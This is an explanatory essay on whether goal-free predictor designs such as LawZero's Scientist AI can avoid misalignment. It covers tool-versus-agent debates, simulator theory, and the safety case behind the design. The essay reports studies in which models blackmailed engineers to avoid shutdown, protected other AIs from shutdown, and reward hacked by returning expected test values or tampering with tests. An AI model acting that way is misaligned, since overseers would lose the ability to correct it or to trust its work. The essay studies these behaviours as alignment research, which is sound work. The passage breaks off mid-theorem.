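# Can removing an AI system's goals remove misalignment, or does capability bring goals back?

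## What it would mean for an AI system to be unable to be misaligned

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what their developers and users intend. A system is misaligned when it steers events towards outcomes that those people did not intend. A modest example would be a trading program that meets its profit target by breaking the law. Researchers worry most about a system far more capable than any person that works to prevent its own shutdown. Most alignment research assumes that capable AI will have goals and tries to make them the right ones, but a smaller group of researchers proposes to leave the goals out. They would build a predictor, a system that outputs estimates of what is or will be true, such as the probability that a drug works. They would keep it from becoming an agent, a system that selects actions according to their expected outcomes.

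Critics reply that goals come back as the system becomes more capable, through its training, the questions people ask it, or the software people build around it. The dispute involves two questions, and arguments about one are often mistaken for arguments about the other. The first is whether the predictor itself acquires goals. The second is whether the larger system that contains it, including software and users, behaves as an agent.

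### The claim and its limits

The argument for leaving goals out is that misalignment means steering towards unintended outcomes, and steering requires favouring some outcomes over others. On this view, a system without goals favours no outcome, so it cannot be misaligned. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) present the most ambitious recent version of this idea. They are designing a system at the research organisation LawZero that would be "incapable of holding or pursuing goals of its own". They model it on the laws of physics, which give the same prediction of where an apple will fall whoever is sleeping under the tree.

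The argument is valid almost by definition, so it establishes only that a system without goals cannot be misaligned, which is a narrower property than being safe. Such a system can still be wrong, and a wrong estimate of a drug's side effects can kill people even though the system isn't steering toward any outcome. People can also use the system for bad purposes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the Scientist AI plan at length, says that the plan addresses accidental loss of control and that misuse needs further measures.

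Being unable to be misaligned is also different from behaving well. Suppose developers train an assistant by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. If they specify the reward badly, the assistant may earn it without doing what they intended. Even if they specify it well, the assistant may learn a goal that matches the intended one in every situation they tried but differs from it elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues discuss both failures. Tests of behaviour may not reveal them, because a system with a bad goal can behave well under test when good behaviour serves that goal. A design with no place for goals would avoid both failures because the system would have no goal to get wrong. But developers do not write the inside of a neural network by hand. They choose the data, the training objective and how the outputs are used, and the claim that these choices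 leave no place for goals needs its own evidence.

### The three parts of agency

Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a combination of three things, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is how much its behaviour favours some outcomes over others and adapts to reach them. Intelligence covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what it knows.

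A bathroom scale has very little of any of these, and its only affordance is displaying a number. A chess engine is strongly goal-directed, since it selects moves that help it win, but it can act only on the board and its intelligence is limited to one game. Language models are harder to classify. A base model, which developers have trained only to predict text, has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but can only produce text. With internet access, it can send emails, query databases and run code. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that such a model is not goal-directed as a predictor of its training text, but that developers can easily make it goal-directed through further training or through the setting in which they deploy it.

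In an example from Fornasiere and colleagues, a classifier estimates the probability that an item belongs to class A rather than class B, and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. If the true chance of class A is *p* and the classifier reports *q*, its expected score is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*). This is highest when *q* = *p*, so the score rewards only honest estimates. If class A is given double weight, the best report becomes *q* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*), and the classifier should report a one-in-three chance as one in two. Fornasiere and colleagues count the weighted classifier as having a preference. If this is a preference, it concerns which mistakes to make, and is still far from planning to bring anything about.

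Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one of the three parts greatly reduces the danger. A brilliant system with no affordances cannot affect the world, and a system with every affordance but no goals has no reason to use them for one outcome rather than another. Removing affordances is less reliable than removing goals, because a useful predictor must at least tell people things. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a system confined to an isolated computer has some affordances, through the people who operate it. Safety therefore depends mostly on the absence of goals. But if goal-directedness comes in degrees, as the definition allows, then reducing it makes misalignment less likely or less severe, while the promised system, one "incapable" of misalignment, would need to have none, or so little that it never matters.

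### Goals in behaviour and goals inside the system

One way to test whether a system's goal-directedness is zero is to look only at its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) count a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that the hypothesis that it is optimising for that goal predicts what it does. For every level of success the system could attain, they take the most random behaviour that achieves that level, and find which of these behaviours best predicts the system's actual choices. If a mouse at a fork with cheese on the left turns left half the time, the hypothesis predicts its choices no better than blind guessing, and the score is zero. If the mouse turns left nine times in ten, the score is about half a bit, and if it always turns left, the score is one bit.

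*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) collects cases where this kind of measure can mislead. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wanders aimlessly looks the same as one that searches for cheese as well as possible. The mouse's behaviour also doesn't settle whether it wants any cheese, this particular cheese, cheese now, or just to stop being hungry. Failure is ambiguous too, since a system may miss a target because it lacks the ability or because it was never aiming for it. Some researchers address this last problem by measuring the ability separately and then checking how much of it the system uses.

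The other approach looks for goals represented inside the system. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on 300 random grids, ten times on each. The model chose fewer optimal moves as the grids grew larger and the walls denser, while rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. This behaviour alone could suggest a minor goal of collecting keys, but the model might equally have treated the key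 as a cue that usually matters in such puzzles.

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that read information from a network's internal activity, and used them to recover a rough map of where the model and the goal square were. The model's moves broadly agreed with that map. This is good evidence that the model keeps track of a target, but weaker evidence that it has goals of its own, because the target came from the prompt.

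Whether an AI system can be misaligned depends on which definition of a goal we use. Under the behavioural definition, the same network can lack goals when it answers isolated questions but have them when a program feeds its answers back to it and carries them out. We can therefore test whether a system lacks goals, but only in the settings we try. Under the internal definition, a predictor could have a goal that has never shown in its behaviour, so no record of good behaviour would rule one out. Conversely, a company's software may drive events towards an outcome that no single component represents.

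Graded tests of behaviour help with part of this. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one that Chiappetta and Mahari derived from American case law on intent. At level zero a system is purely reactive, at level one it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and at level three it holds the goal through distractions. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measure depends on how the observer has modelled the system. That seems too strong for this purpose. An observer can see that a mouse finds another way round each time someone blocks its path, without deciding whether its goal is "cheese" or "cheese now". But their argument does count against certifying outright that a system has no goals.

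### Why the goal matters less than having one

Instrumental goals are goals that people pursue because they help with almost any other goal. For example, a woman saving to open a bakery and a man saving to sail round the world both want money and good health. Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. Staying in operation, gaining control over its surroundings and learning more about them help an agent with nearly every task, so it may resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a harmful goal and it bears no one ill will.

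Some researchers want to remove all of a system's goals, not just the bad ones, because even a harmless goal can lead to dangerous instrumental goals, such as staying switched on. A system that isn't trying to achieve anything has no use for staying on. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that a wide range of goals leads to such instrumental goals but argues that not all do, and points to systems with narrowly bounded goals. So the danger depends on how much time and how many resources a goal involves, as well as on whether the system has a goal at all.

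### Tools, oracles and services

The modern form of the dispute dates from 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute took it for granted that advanced AI would be an agent rather than a tool. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes but only scores the possible routes, displays the best and leaves the user to decide what to do. In his account, both kinds of program first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the calculation, with the likely consequences and the alternatives. The programs differ only in this last instruction,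 and Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always write the tool's version, which is safer.

He distinguished this from the institute's idea of an "oracle", an AI with its own goals that people confine and allow only to answer questions. A tool would not need confining because it would have no goals of its own. He also addressed the worry that a tool would need to act to gather information, saying it would take its data as fixed and report if more data would help.

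Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the proposal was simple to state in English but hard to build. He identified four parts that nobody knew how to build: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of consequences, a planner that works without checking every possible action, and a way of explaining the result. He put the most emphasis on the explanation. The true reason the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move is a tree of billions of positions, so something must select what to tell the user, and it may select by the wrong criterion. If the criterion favors accurate forecasts that the user believes, the system might tell a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease that death is certain. The patient could then despair and die, which would make the forecast correct and the cost zero.

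The example works only if the program chooses its words for their effect on the reader, which Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to do. Drexler later made the distinction more precise by arguing that optimising advice for results favours manipulating the client, but optimising it for results *on condition that* the client takes a given action need not. A weaker version of Yudkowsky's objection still holds, which is that someone should write down the rule for selecting advice and show that it does not favour manipulation.

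Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the options the names that later writers use. In Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out one command and waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own over long periods. The term "oracle" covers both tools with no goals and agents whose only permitted action is to answer. Drexler applied the question to whole economies instead of single machines. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services (translation, design, the development of further services), in which agents would be one kind of product and not the source of progress. He argued that such a collection is not equivalent to one agent maximising one quantity, even if some of its members are agents. He left open the conditions under which the collection as a whole would avoid behaving like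 an agent.

### Three claims under one slogan

"Capability brings goals back" can mean three separate things.

The claim that capability brings goals back can mean that training for capability creates goals in the predictor itself (the creation claim). *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs trained to be more effective "tend to get more driven". Its evidence includes Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values instead of solving the problem. But according to the supplement, training rewards this kind of cheating when it goes unnoticed. The example therefore shows what can happen when developers reward results, but not what happens when they reward only accurate prediction.

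The claim that capability brings goals back can mean that a capable predictor is easy to turn into an agent, which is the conversion claim. Bengio and colleagues, who propose Scientist AI, concede this and describe how to do it. A user asks the system what one should do to achieve some goal, does it, reports what happened, and asks again. A scaffold, ordinary code that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its outputs, can do this in the user's place. The combined system then pursues whatever goal the user supplied, even though the predictor need not change and may have no goals at any point.

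It can also mean that only something that pursues goals can solve hard problems. If this necessity claim is true, a system without goals would be safe but weak. Grace quotes an early version from Yudkowsky, that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to choose what to learn and which of countless possible answers to consider. The supplement adds that longer tasks demand more initiative. Yudkowsky's version conflates two senses of "goal". A route planner such as Google Maps directs its own computation, searching efficiently and dropping unpromising routes early, but it does not act to change the traffic. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether scientific research at the highest level can work the same way, with all the direction inside the calculation and none of it aimed at the world. Route planning is too easy a case to settle that disagreement.

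Events since 2012 support some of these claims more than others. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a forum discussion held eleven years after the exchange, one participant credited Karnofsky with foreseeing systems that generate answers and do not act. The same participant thought that the writer Gwern Branwen, who had predicted that agents would prove more capable and more valuable than tools, was winning in the end, since developers were turning the new systems into agents as fast as they could. This strongly supports the conversion claim, because it shows that people can turn tools into agents and want to. It also gives the necessity claim some support, since buyers seem to find agents more useful. It doesn't test the creation claim, because when developers add goals on purpose, we can't tell whether goals would have appeared anyway.

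## How goals enter a predictor through the people it imitates

A fair test of the creation claim needs a model that nobody has tried to turn into an agent. Base models come closest, because their developers never reward them for completing tasks. But people wrote most of the text these models learn to predict, and they had goals in writing it, such as selling a car or winning an argument. Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), points out that the patterns a model learns from such text carry the writers' goals. He adds that self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are common themes in human writing, so imitation may reinforce these instrumental goals.

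### From a writer's aims to a model's output

A base model receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next. It usually isn't told who the writer is, but its prediction should depend on the writer, because a sales pitch and a complaint about the same car continue differently. Training therefore favours a model that uses clues about the writer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model completed a short story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent what David wants and how he might get it.

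We can write the ideal prediction as an average over possible writers *w*:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(*w* | text) × P(next word | *w*, text)

The first factor is the probability that *w* wrote the text so far. The second is the probability that *w* would continue with that word. Suppose a model assigns a 1 per cent chance that the author of some code is a saboteur, and a saboteur would be 20 times more likely than an honest programmer to write the next line. After that line, the chance rises to about 17 per cent, and the model's predictions shift towards more sabotage. The goal enters through the second factor, because a saboteur's next line serves the sabotage. Real models only approximate this sum, but no step in it requires the model to have a goal of its own.

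When a model generates text, its own words become part of the evidence about the writer, so a character who has started to scheme will tend to keep scheming. Marks and colleagues show how readily a model fills in a character's aims. They wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, which mentioned taking care not to reveal a secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and they find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged it. The experimenters had already written that there was a secret goal, so the example shows where the model finds a goal for a character, not that it had been hiding one.

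The designers of Scientist AI hope contextualization will make goals less likely to enter this way. It means rewriting the training text to distinguish "source S claimed X" from "X is true".

### The simulator and its characters

The best-known account comes from *Simulators* (2022), a post by the pseudonymous writer Janus about GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. Janus observed that GPT doesn't seem to pursue any goal across everything it writes, yet a prompt can make it behave as if it had one. The post explains this by distinguishing the model, which is a simulator, from what it simulates, which may or may not be an agent. Similarly, the laws of physics govern both people and rocks but have no goals themselves. Janus says this account holds only if training has not given the model an objective of its own besides prediction.

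Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains that a predictor is not an agent, a genie or an oracle. A genie told "Please write me a poem about cats" would write the poem. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same words without the usual chat formatting, it treated them as a line in a data file and completed the file.

Marks and colleagues extend the idea to AI assistants. In their account, a model learns to play many characters while it learns to predict text, and further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They trace this view to Janus, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) and several others. One piece of evidence is that models trained to write insecure code can start expressing a wish to harm people, although nobody trained them to. The model generalises from what the code implies about the character who would write it. When the training prompts explicitly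 ask for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour doesn't appear. Marks and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strongly controls this effect. The same pattern is active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters, which suggests that the training brought back a villainous character the model had already learned.

This leaves open whether anything besides the characters has goals. Marks and colleagues describe views ranging from the model as something like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no aims for it, to the model as an alien actor, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. In a test relevant to this question, they wrote prompts in which a user offers two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one that it tends to reject, and says that a coin flip will decide between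 them. The model had to continue the *user's* words at the point where the coin lands, so a pure predictor should give heads and tails about equal chances. In one version, heads meant a problem about dice and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions it favoured the preferred task, whereas its base model typically stayed near 50 per cent.

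So after further training, the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. The base model's result fits the simulator view, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the test checked only for preferences that the finished Claude is known to have. It would have missed any other preference in the base model.

### When a character's words become actions

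If the simulator view is right, a predictor can write the words of someone with goals without having any itself. The larger system it belongs to can still behave as an agent. If a character writes a blackmail email and a scaffold sends it, the recipient faces the same threat whether the goal belongs to the network or only to the character.

Anthropic ran into this with its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios where they could use software tools, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) puts the rate for Claude Opus 4 at up to 96 per cent. In a technical post with the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible explanations: the training meant to make Claude behave well backfired, training for other skills had a bad side effect, or the safety training missed situations of this kind and left the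 model to fall back on what it had learned from text. They think the last is largely responsible. On this explanation, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

Two of their results fit this. In a similar scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name. They also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the material was unrelated to the scenario.

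The second result shows that reading can change the behaviour, but not that reading caused it, since good examples might also offset a problem with another cause. Anthropic looked for a cause in the later training, but the runs it describes used alignment data and exercises aimed at harmlessness, so we can learn little from them about the effect of rewarding a model for finishing coding tasks. Anthropic was also studying its own models, so outsiders would need to repeat the work before we put much weight on the explanation.

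The distinction between simulator and character still suggests a remedy, which is to change how the model expects an AI character to behave. But making the character good may not be enough. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be honest in saying he doesn't know, but the system would still deceive its user, because the model has the information. They also note that a story can go wrong without any character planning it. For example, a model might play a sincerely helpful assistant in a story where the assistant slowly becomes corrupt.

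### Changing what a model reads about AI

If characters bring goals with them, then changing what a model reads about AI should change how it behaves as an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which is small by current standards, and read about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). One model read ordinary web text, and another read web text with most of the discussion of AI filtered out. Two more read the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in the documents given to one model and badly in those given to the other.

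The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action was always one that would help with many different goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one scenario the AI is designing its successor, and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over to new scenarios. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

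| What the model read | Scenarios like those in the added documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues call this evidence of "self-fulfilling" misalignment and alignment, but the evidence for alignment is much better. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45 or 51 per cent doesn't show a leaning towards misalignment, and the documents about badly behaved AIs made no difference on new scenarios. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent is stronger evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes misaligned choices more likely. They couldn't afford to repeat the training with different random starting points, so chance may account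 for some of the smaller differences.

No one had rewarded these models for results, so training on text alone was enough to change which goals their AI character appeared to have. But the models were only choosing between two written options, which is very different from pursuing a goal. Tice and colleagues note that the questions measure a propensity, not the ability to carry anything out.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied behaviour closer to real tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the request, such as writing a product review that hides the faults. The researchers gave pretrained models further training on invented documents. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other described it as never doing so. Neither set contained a demonstration of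 reward hacking. Training on the first set raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, while training on the second set instead lowered it to 3.5 per cent. In a separate base model, from Anthropic's smaller Haiku line, the rate rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent with the first set or fell to 2.9 per cent with the second.

The models' written reasoning also changed. The largest model reasoned about how to obtain reward in 0.5 per cent of its answers before training on documents that said Claude is driven to maximise reward, and in 7.3 per cent afterwards. This is closer to what critics mean by a goal, since the model had taken an aim from a description of itself and used it to decide what to do. In one of the smaller models the same documents failed to increase reward hacking, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. They describe the work as preliminary and name the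 large volume of documents as a key limitation. Some of their criteria were also loose enough for a harmless answer to count as a hack. After realistic further training, the most harmful effects, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, disappeared or nearly disappeared.

### How long a character's goals last

In a base model, a character lasts only as long as the text supports it. If a new prompt starts a recipe, the model writes as a cook, and the plans of a saboteur it played in the previous prompt don't carry over. If the simulator view is right, this is an advantage over an agent with one lasting aim, because nothing would lead the model to protect one character's plans while it plays another.

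The tendency to produce a certain kind of character can last much longer. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same further training on example conversations and preferred answers, without reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. They then prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The documents about badly behaved AIs had no lasting harmful effect, and the model trained on them ended up better than the ordinary one.

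A goal can therefore appear in many conversations without carrying over from one to the next. If a company starts a thousand copies of a model with the same instruction, and each copy produces an assistant that would rather keep running, the copies will act alike without sharing any memory. A single long task may also keep one character going throughout, which gives it enough time to do harm.

In the discussion under *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a post about artificial superintelligence, one participant argued for separating the simulator from the characters it plays. On this view, rewarding a model for solving hard problems builds up machinery that doesn't imitate anyone, so a familiar character becomes a poor guide to what the model will do. Another participant replied that the separation made sense for base models, which can play many different authors, but is much less useful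 once a single personality is stable across prompts. Marks and colleagues accept that the Assistant's character could become a poorer guide as developers add more training after the prediction stage. They had the impression that it remained as good a guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this training, but they did not measure this.

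## A design meant to leave goals out: Scientist AI

The designers of Scientist AI accept that a model trained to imitate people can pick up those people's goals. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the work, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that some recent models have disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain as a way of earning reward. But people protect others like themselves, so he suspects the models learned the behavior by imitating people.

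His remedy is to train the Scientist AI predictor to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, instead of predicting what a person would write next. This is meant to keep out goals that come from the text it learns from. Its developers would also never reward it for the effects of its answers, which is meant to keep out goals that come from reinforcement learning.

In the 2025 plan by Bengio and colleagues, a world model generated theories and an inference machine used them to answer questions. The 2026 design has a predictor that assigns probabilities and an explainer that proposes hypotheses. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal safety case for the predictor and noted that the case depends on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

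### From a claim to a probability

Fornasiere and colleagues explain the design with the example of someone flooding the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on that text would learn to repeat the claim, and every further copy would make the problem harder to fix. Before Scientist AI received the text, software would rewrite each claim as a record of who said it, where and when. Such a record can be true even if the claim is false. For example, one might report that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

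Every record is either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems. Everything else, including nearly all ordinary text, is recorded as a communication act, which is a statement that a source said something. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, so it is recorded as the true statement that a certain person said "Hello!".

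The predictor then learns to estimate the probability of one statement given others. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach by starting from some initial probabilities (the prior) and updating them on all the data. Bayes' rule gives the update:

P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(hypothesis) × P(data | hypothesis)

A hypothesis gets a high probability if it was plausible to begin with and made the data likely. LawZero's intended prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions.

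An example with invented numbers shows how this handles the flood. Start with even odds between a flat and a round Earth. Suppose a flat-Earth post is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the Earth is flat, while a set of satellite measurements is a million times as likely if it is round. After one post and the measurements, the probability of a flat Earth is about 1.5 in a million. But a reasoner that treated every post as independent evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 each time, and after 35 posts it would think the Earth was probably flat, despite the measurements. It could avoid this mistake by considering that the posts share a cause, such as a community whose members repeat the same belief. A thousand more posts would then be evidence about the community, and would barely change the probability of a flat Earth.

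A trained model called the explainer proposes statements that might account for a record, for example that the writer belongs to a group or is joking. The predictor assigns a probability to each, and the system can average over several sets of proposals. Whenever a source has claimed X, the explainer must also propose "X is true", so the predictor has to give a probability for the claim itself, even on topics where nobody has measured anything. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody has measured anything for most of the topics we want to ask about, such as what people actually want.

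LawZero doesn't require the explainer to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call it the generator, say it may produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the predictor evaluates them neutrally. They also expect the written explanations to make a goal harder to hide. The predictor has no drive to find things out, so if two theories fit the past data equally well, it averages over both and doesn't seek an experiment to distinguish them.

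Before releasing an answer, ordinary code queries the predictor for how much the release would raise the chance of some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues also suggest letting users ask only about facts, and not about how agents would behave. Otherwise someone could ask what an expert chemist would do in their position to make LSD.

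The chemist example shows a limit of contextualization, which changes the form of the training text but doesn't remove what the text reveals about people's goals. LawZero's researchers point out that one could still recover ordinary next-word prediction by asking how likely a source's text is to continue with a given word. Anyone could therefore still get a saboteur's next line by asking what the saboteur would write, but the predictor would give it as an estimate about the saboteur instead of simply continuing in the saboteur's voice.

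### Whether "true" would mean true

LawZero's researchers have specified what a converted record must look like and say that contextualization will be automatic, but they haven't yet given a procedure for converting the web. This could be difficult because a single news article may contain a measurement, a quotation and the reporter's own guess, which the software would have to separate. The researchers treat scientific theories as claims by default but let designers enter some scientific statements as facts, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun. If a false statement is labeled as a fact, the predictor will learn from it as though it were certain. The researchers expect such errors to be rare and would respond with data checks and more cautious predictions.

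The predictor might also learn the wrong meaning of "X is true". If the only evidence on a topic is what people say, it could learn to interpret the phrase as "well-informed people would say X". The two meanings almost always agree, except when well-informed people are wrong.

LawZero's researchers reply that a fact usually explains more of the data than any substitute. If a compound damages the liver, that fact helps explain laboratory results, patients' complaints and warnings in several languages. An alternative meaning that explained all of these equally well would require a longer and less likely hypothesis. This is a good argument about chemistry, where measurements can test the claims. It is weaker for a person's intentions, which nobody can observe directly, and a prediction of harm often depends on intentions. The researchers treat the point as an assumption that needs testing, and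 suggest checking whether the predictor responds consistently to paraphrases and contradictions, and whether it distinguishes questions about a fact from questions about what someone claimed.

### Training that ignores consequences

Suppose developers train a system to forecast bank failures and keep the version whose forecasts are followed by the fewest failures. They might keep a version that falsely reassures depositors, because calm depositors leave their money in the bank. The developers would then have selected the system for influencing depositors, even though nobody asked it to.

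Consequence-invariance rules this out. Informally, it means nothing in training may favour a predictor because of the effects its answers have when people use them. The rule covers rewards, network updates and the choice of which saved version to keep. The predictor can still learn to answer questions *about* consequences, including those of its own answers. Its developers can also record what happened after its release, but they can use that record only as ordinary data in a later training run.

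The rule is easier to follow within one training run than across many. If customers dislike the effects of one predictor's forecasts, its developers may change the design before training the next. That decision depends on the forecasts' consequences, even if every training run follows the rule. This pressure is much weaker than reinforcement learning, which can adjust a network millions of times, but it would be hard to remove from any organisation that wants people to use its product.

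LawZero's researchers also give a formal definition. They consider every way the world might go, and every reshuffling of these possibilities that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probabilities. The simplest example swaps heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. Write Q(y | x) for the probability that the predictor gives to statement y given statement x, and σy for what y becomes after a reshuffling σ. The predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

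Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

In the coin example, the predictor must give heads and tails the same probability. The Bayesian posterior always meets this condition because it depends only on the prior and past data, which the reshuffling doesn't change. A newly created network almost never meets it because its random errors are lopsided. LawZero therefore requires training to treat a predictor and its reshuffled version the same way, rather than requiring every predictor along the way to meet the condition.

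An example from LawZero's researchers shows what the condition achieves. A marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right each turn. The predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and any probability it announces between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes the actual probability. If it announces 0.7, the marker steps right with probability 0.7. Every announcement in that range is therefore perfectly accurate, so the predictor could steer the marker without ever making a false forecast.

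Let b(*z*) be the announced probability at position *z* minus one half, so a positive value pushes the marker right. If the prior treats left and right alike, then swapping them is one of the allowed reshufflings, and consequence-invariance requires

b(−*z*) = −b(*z*)

Mathematicians call a function with this property odd. If the predictor outputs 0.7 at position 1, it must output 0.3 at position −1 and 0.5 at position 0.

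To steer the marker to position 3 from anywhere, the predictor would have to push right at every position below 3, including 1 and −1. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because if it pushes right at 1, it must push equally hard to the left at −1. It can still steer the marker to 0, since pushing left at each positive position and equally hard to the right at its mirror image meets the condition. It could also push the marker towards 3 on the positive side and −3 on the negative side, which would tend to keep it about three steps from where it began. The condition rules out preferring one outcome to its mirror image, but allows a preference for anything that is its own mirror image.

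The researchers' second version of the example has no such exceptions. They arrange the positions in a circle and start the marker at a random point, so no position differs from any other. A consequence-invariant predictor therefore can't aim at any of them.

How much this protects us outside such examples depends on how many equally likely counterparts an outcome has, and on whether someone can express them as questions. LawZero's researchers call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it, which seems to be a serious gap. For example, "the company leaves the system on" is not a mirror image of "the company switches the system off", because it has a different probability and leads to different events. One could assemble a collection of futures with exactly the right probability, but probably no short sentence would describe it. For outcomes like this, the formal condition may rule out very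 little, and the safety argument has to rely on the informal rule instead.

It is also unclear whether ordinary training can meet the formal condition. The researchers believe they can build an objective that has the symmetry by definition. But when training corrects a network's answer to one question, its answers to similarly worded questions shift too, and a reshuffling may separate those questions, so the training updates may lack the symmetry even if the objective has it. The researchers accept that the requirement is strong and hard to check from a system's behaviour. They also leave open exactly how it relates to the informal rule, though they argue that any objective that explicitly rewards an outcome would violate both.

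### The safety bound

Fornasiere and colleagues describe training as a path between two points that both lack goals. It starts at a random network, which has no coherent goals because nothing in it is coherent yet, and moves toward the posterior, which reflects only what the evidence supports. The danger is that training, which will always stop short of the posterior, might stop at a predictor that has acquired a goal.

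The main theorem in the safety case is about these intermediate predictors. The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They count a predictor as dangerous if using it with the harm check in place would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a rise in probability from one in a thousand to one in a hundred increases the log-odds by about 2.3.

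Causing a large harm would usually take many answers. The predictor would have to underestimate the danger each time, in a way that fits the same course of events. It keeps no memory from one question to the next, so the coordination would have to come from the network itself or from a history that the surrounding code supplies. The theorem says that at every step of training,

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

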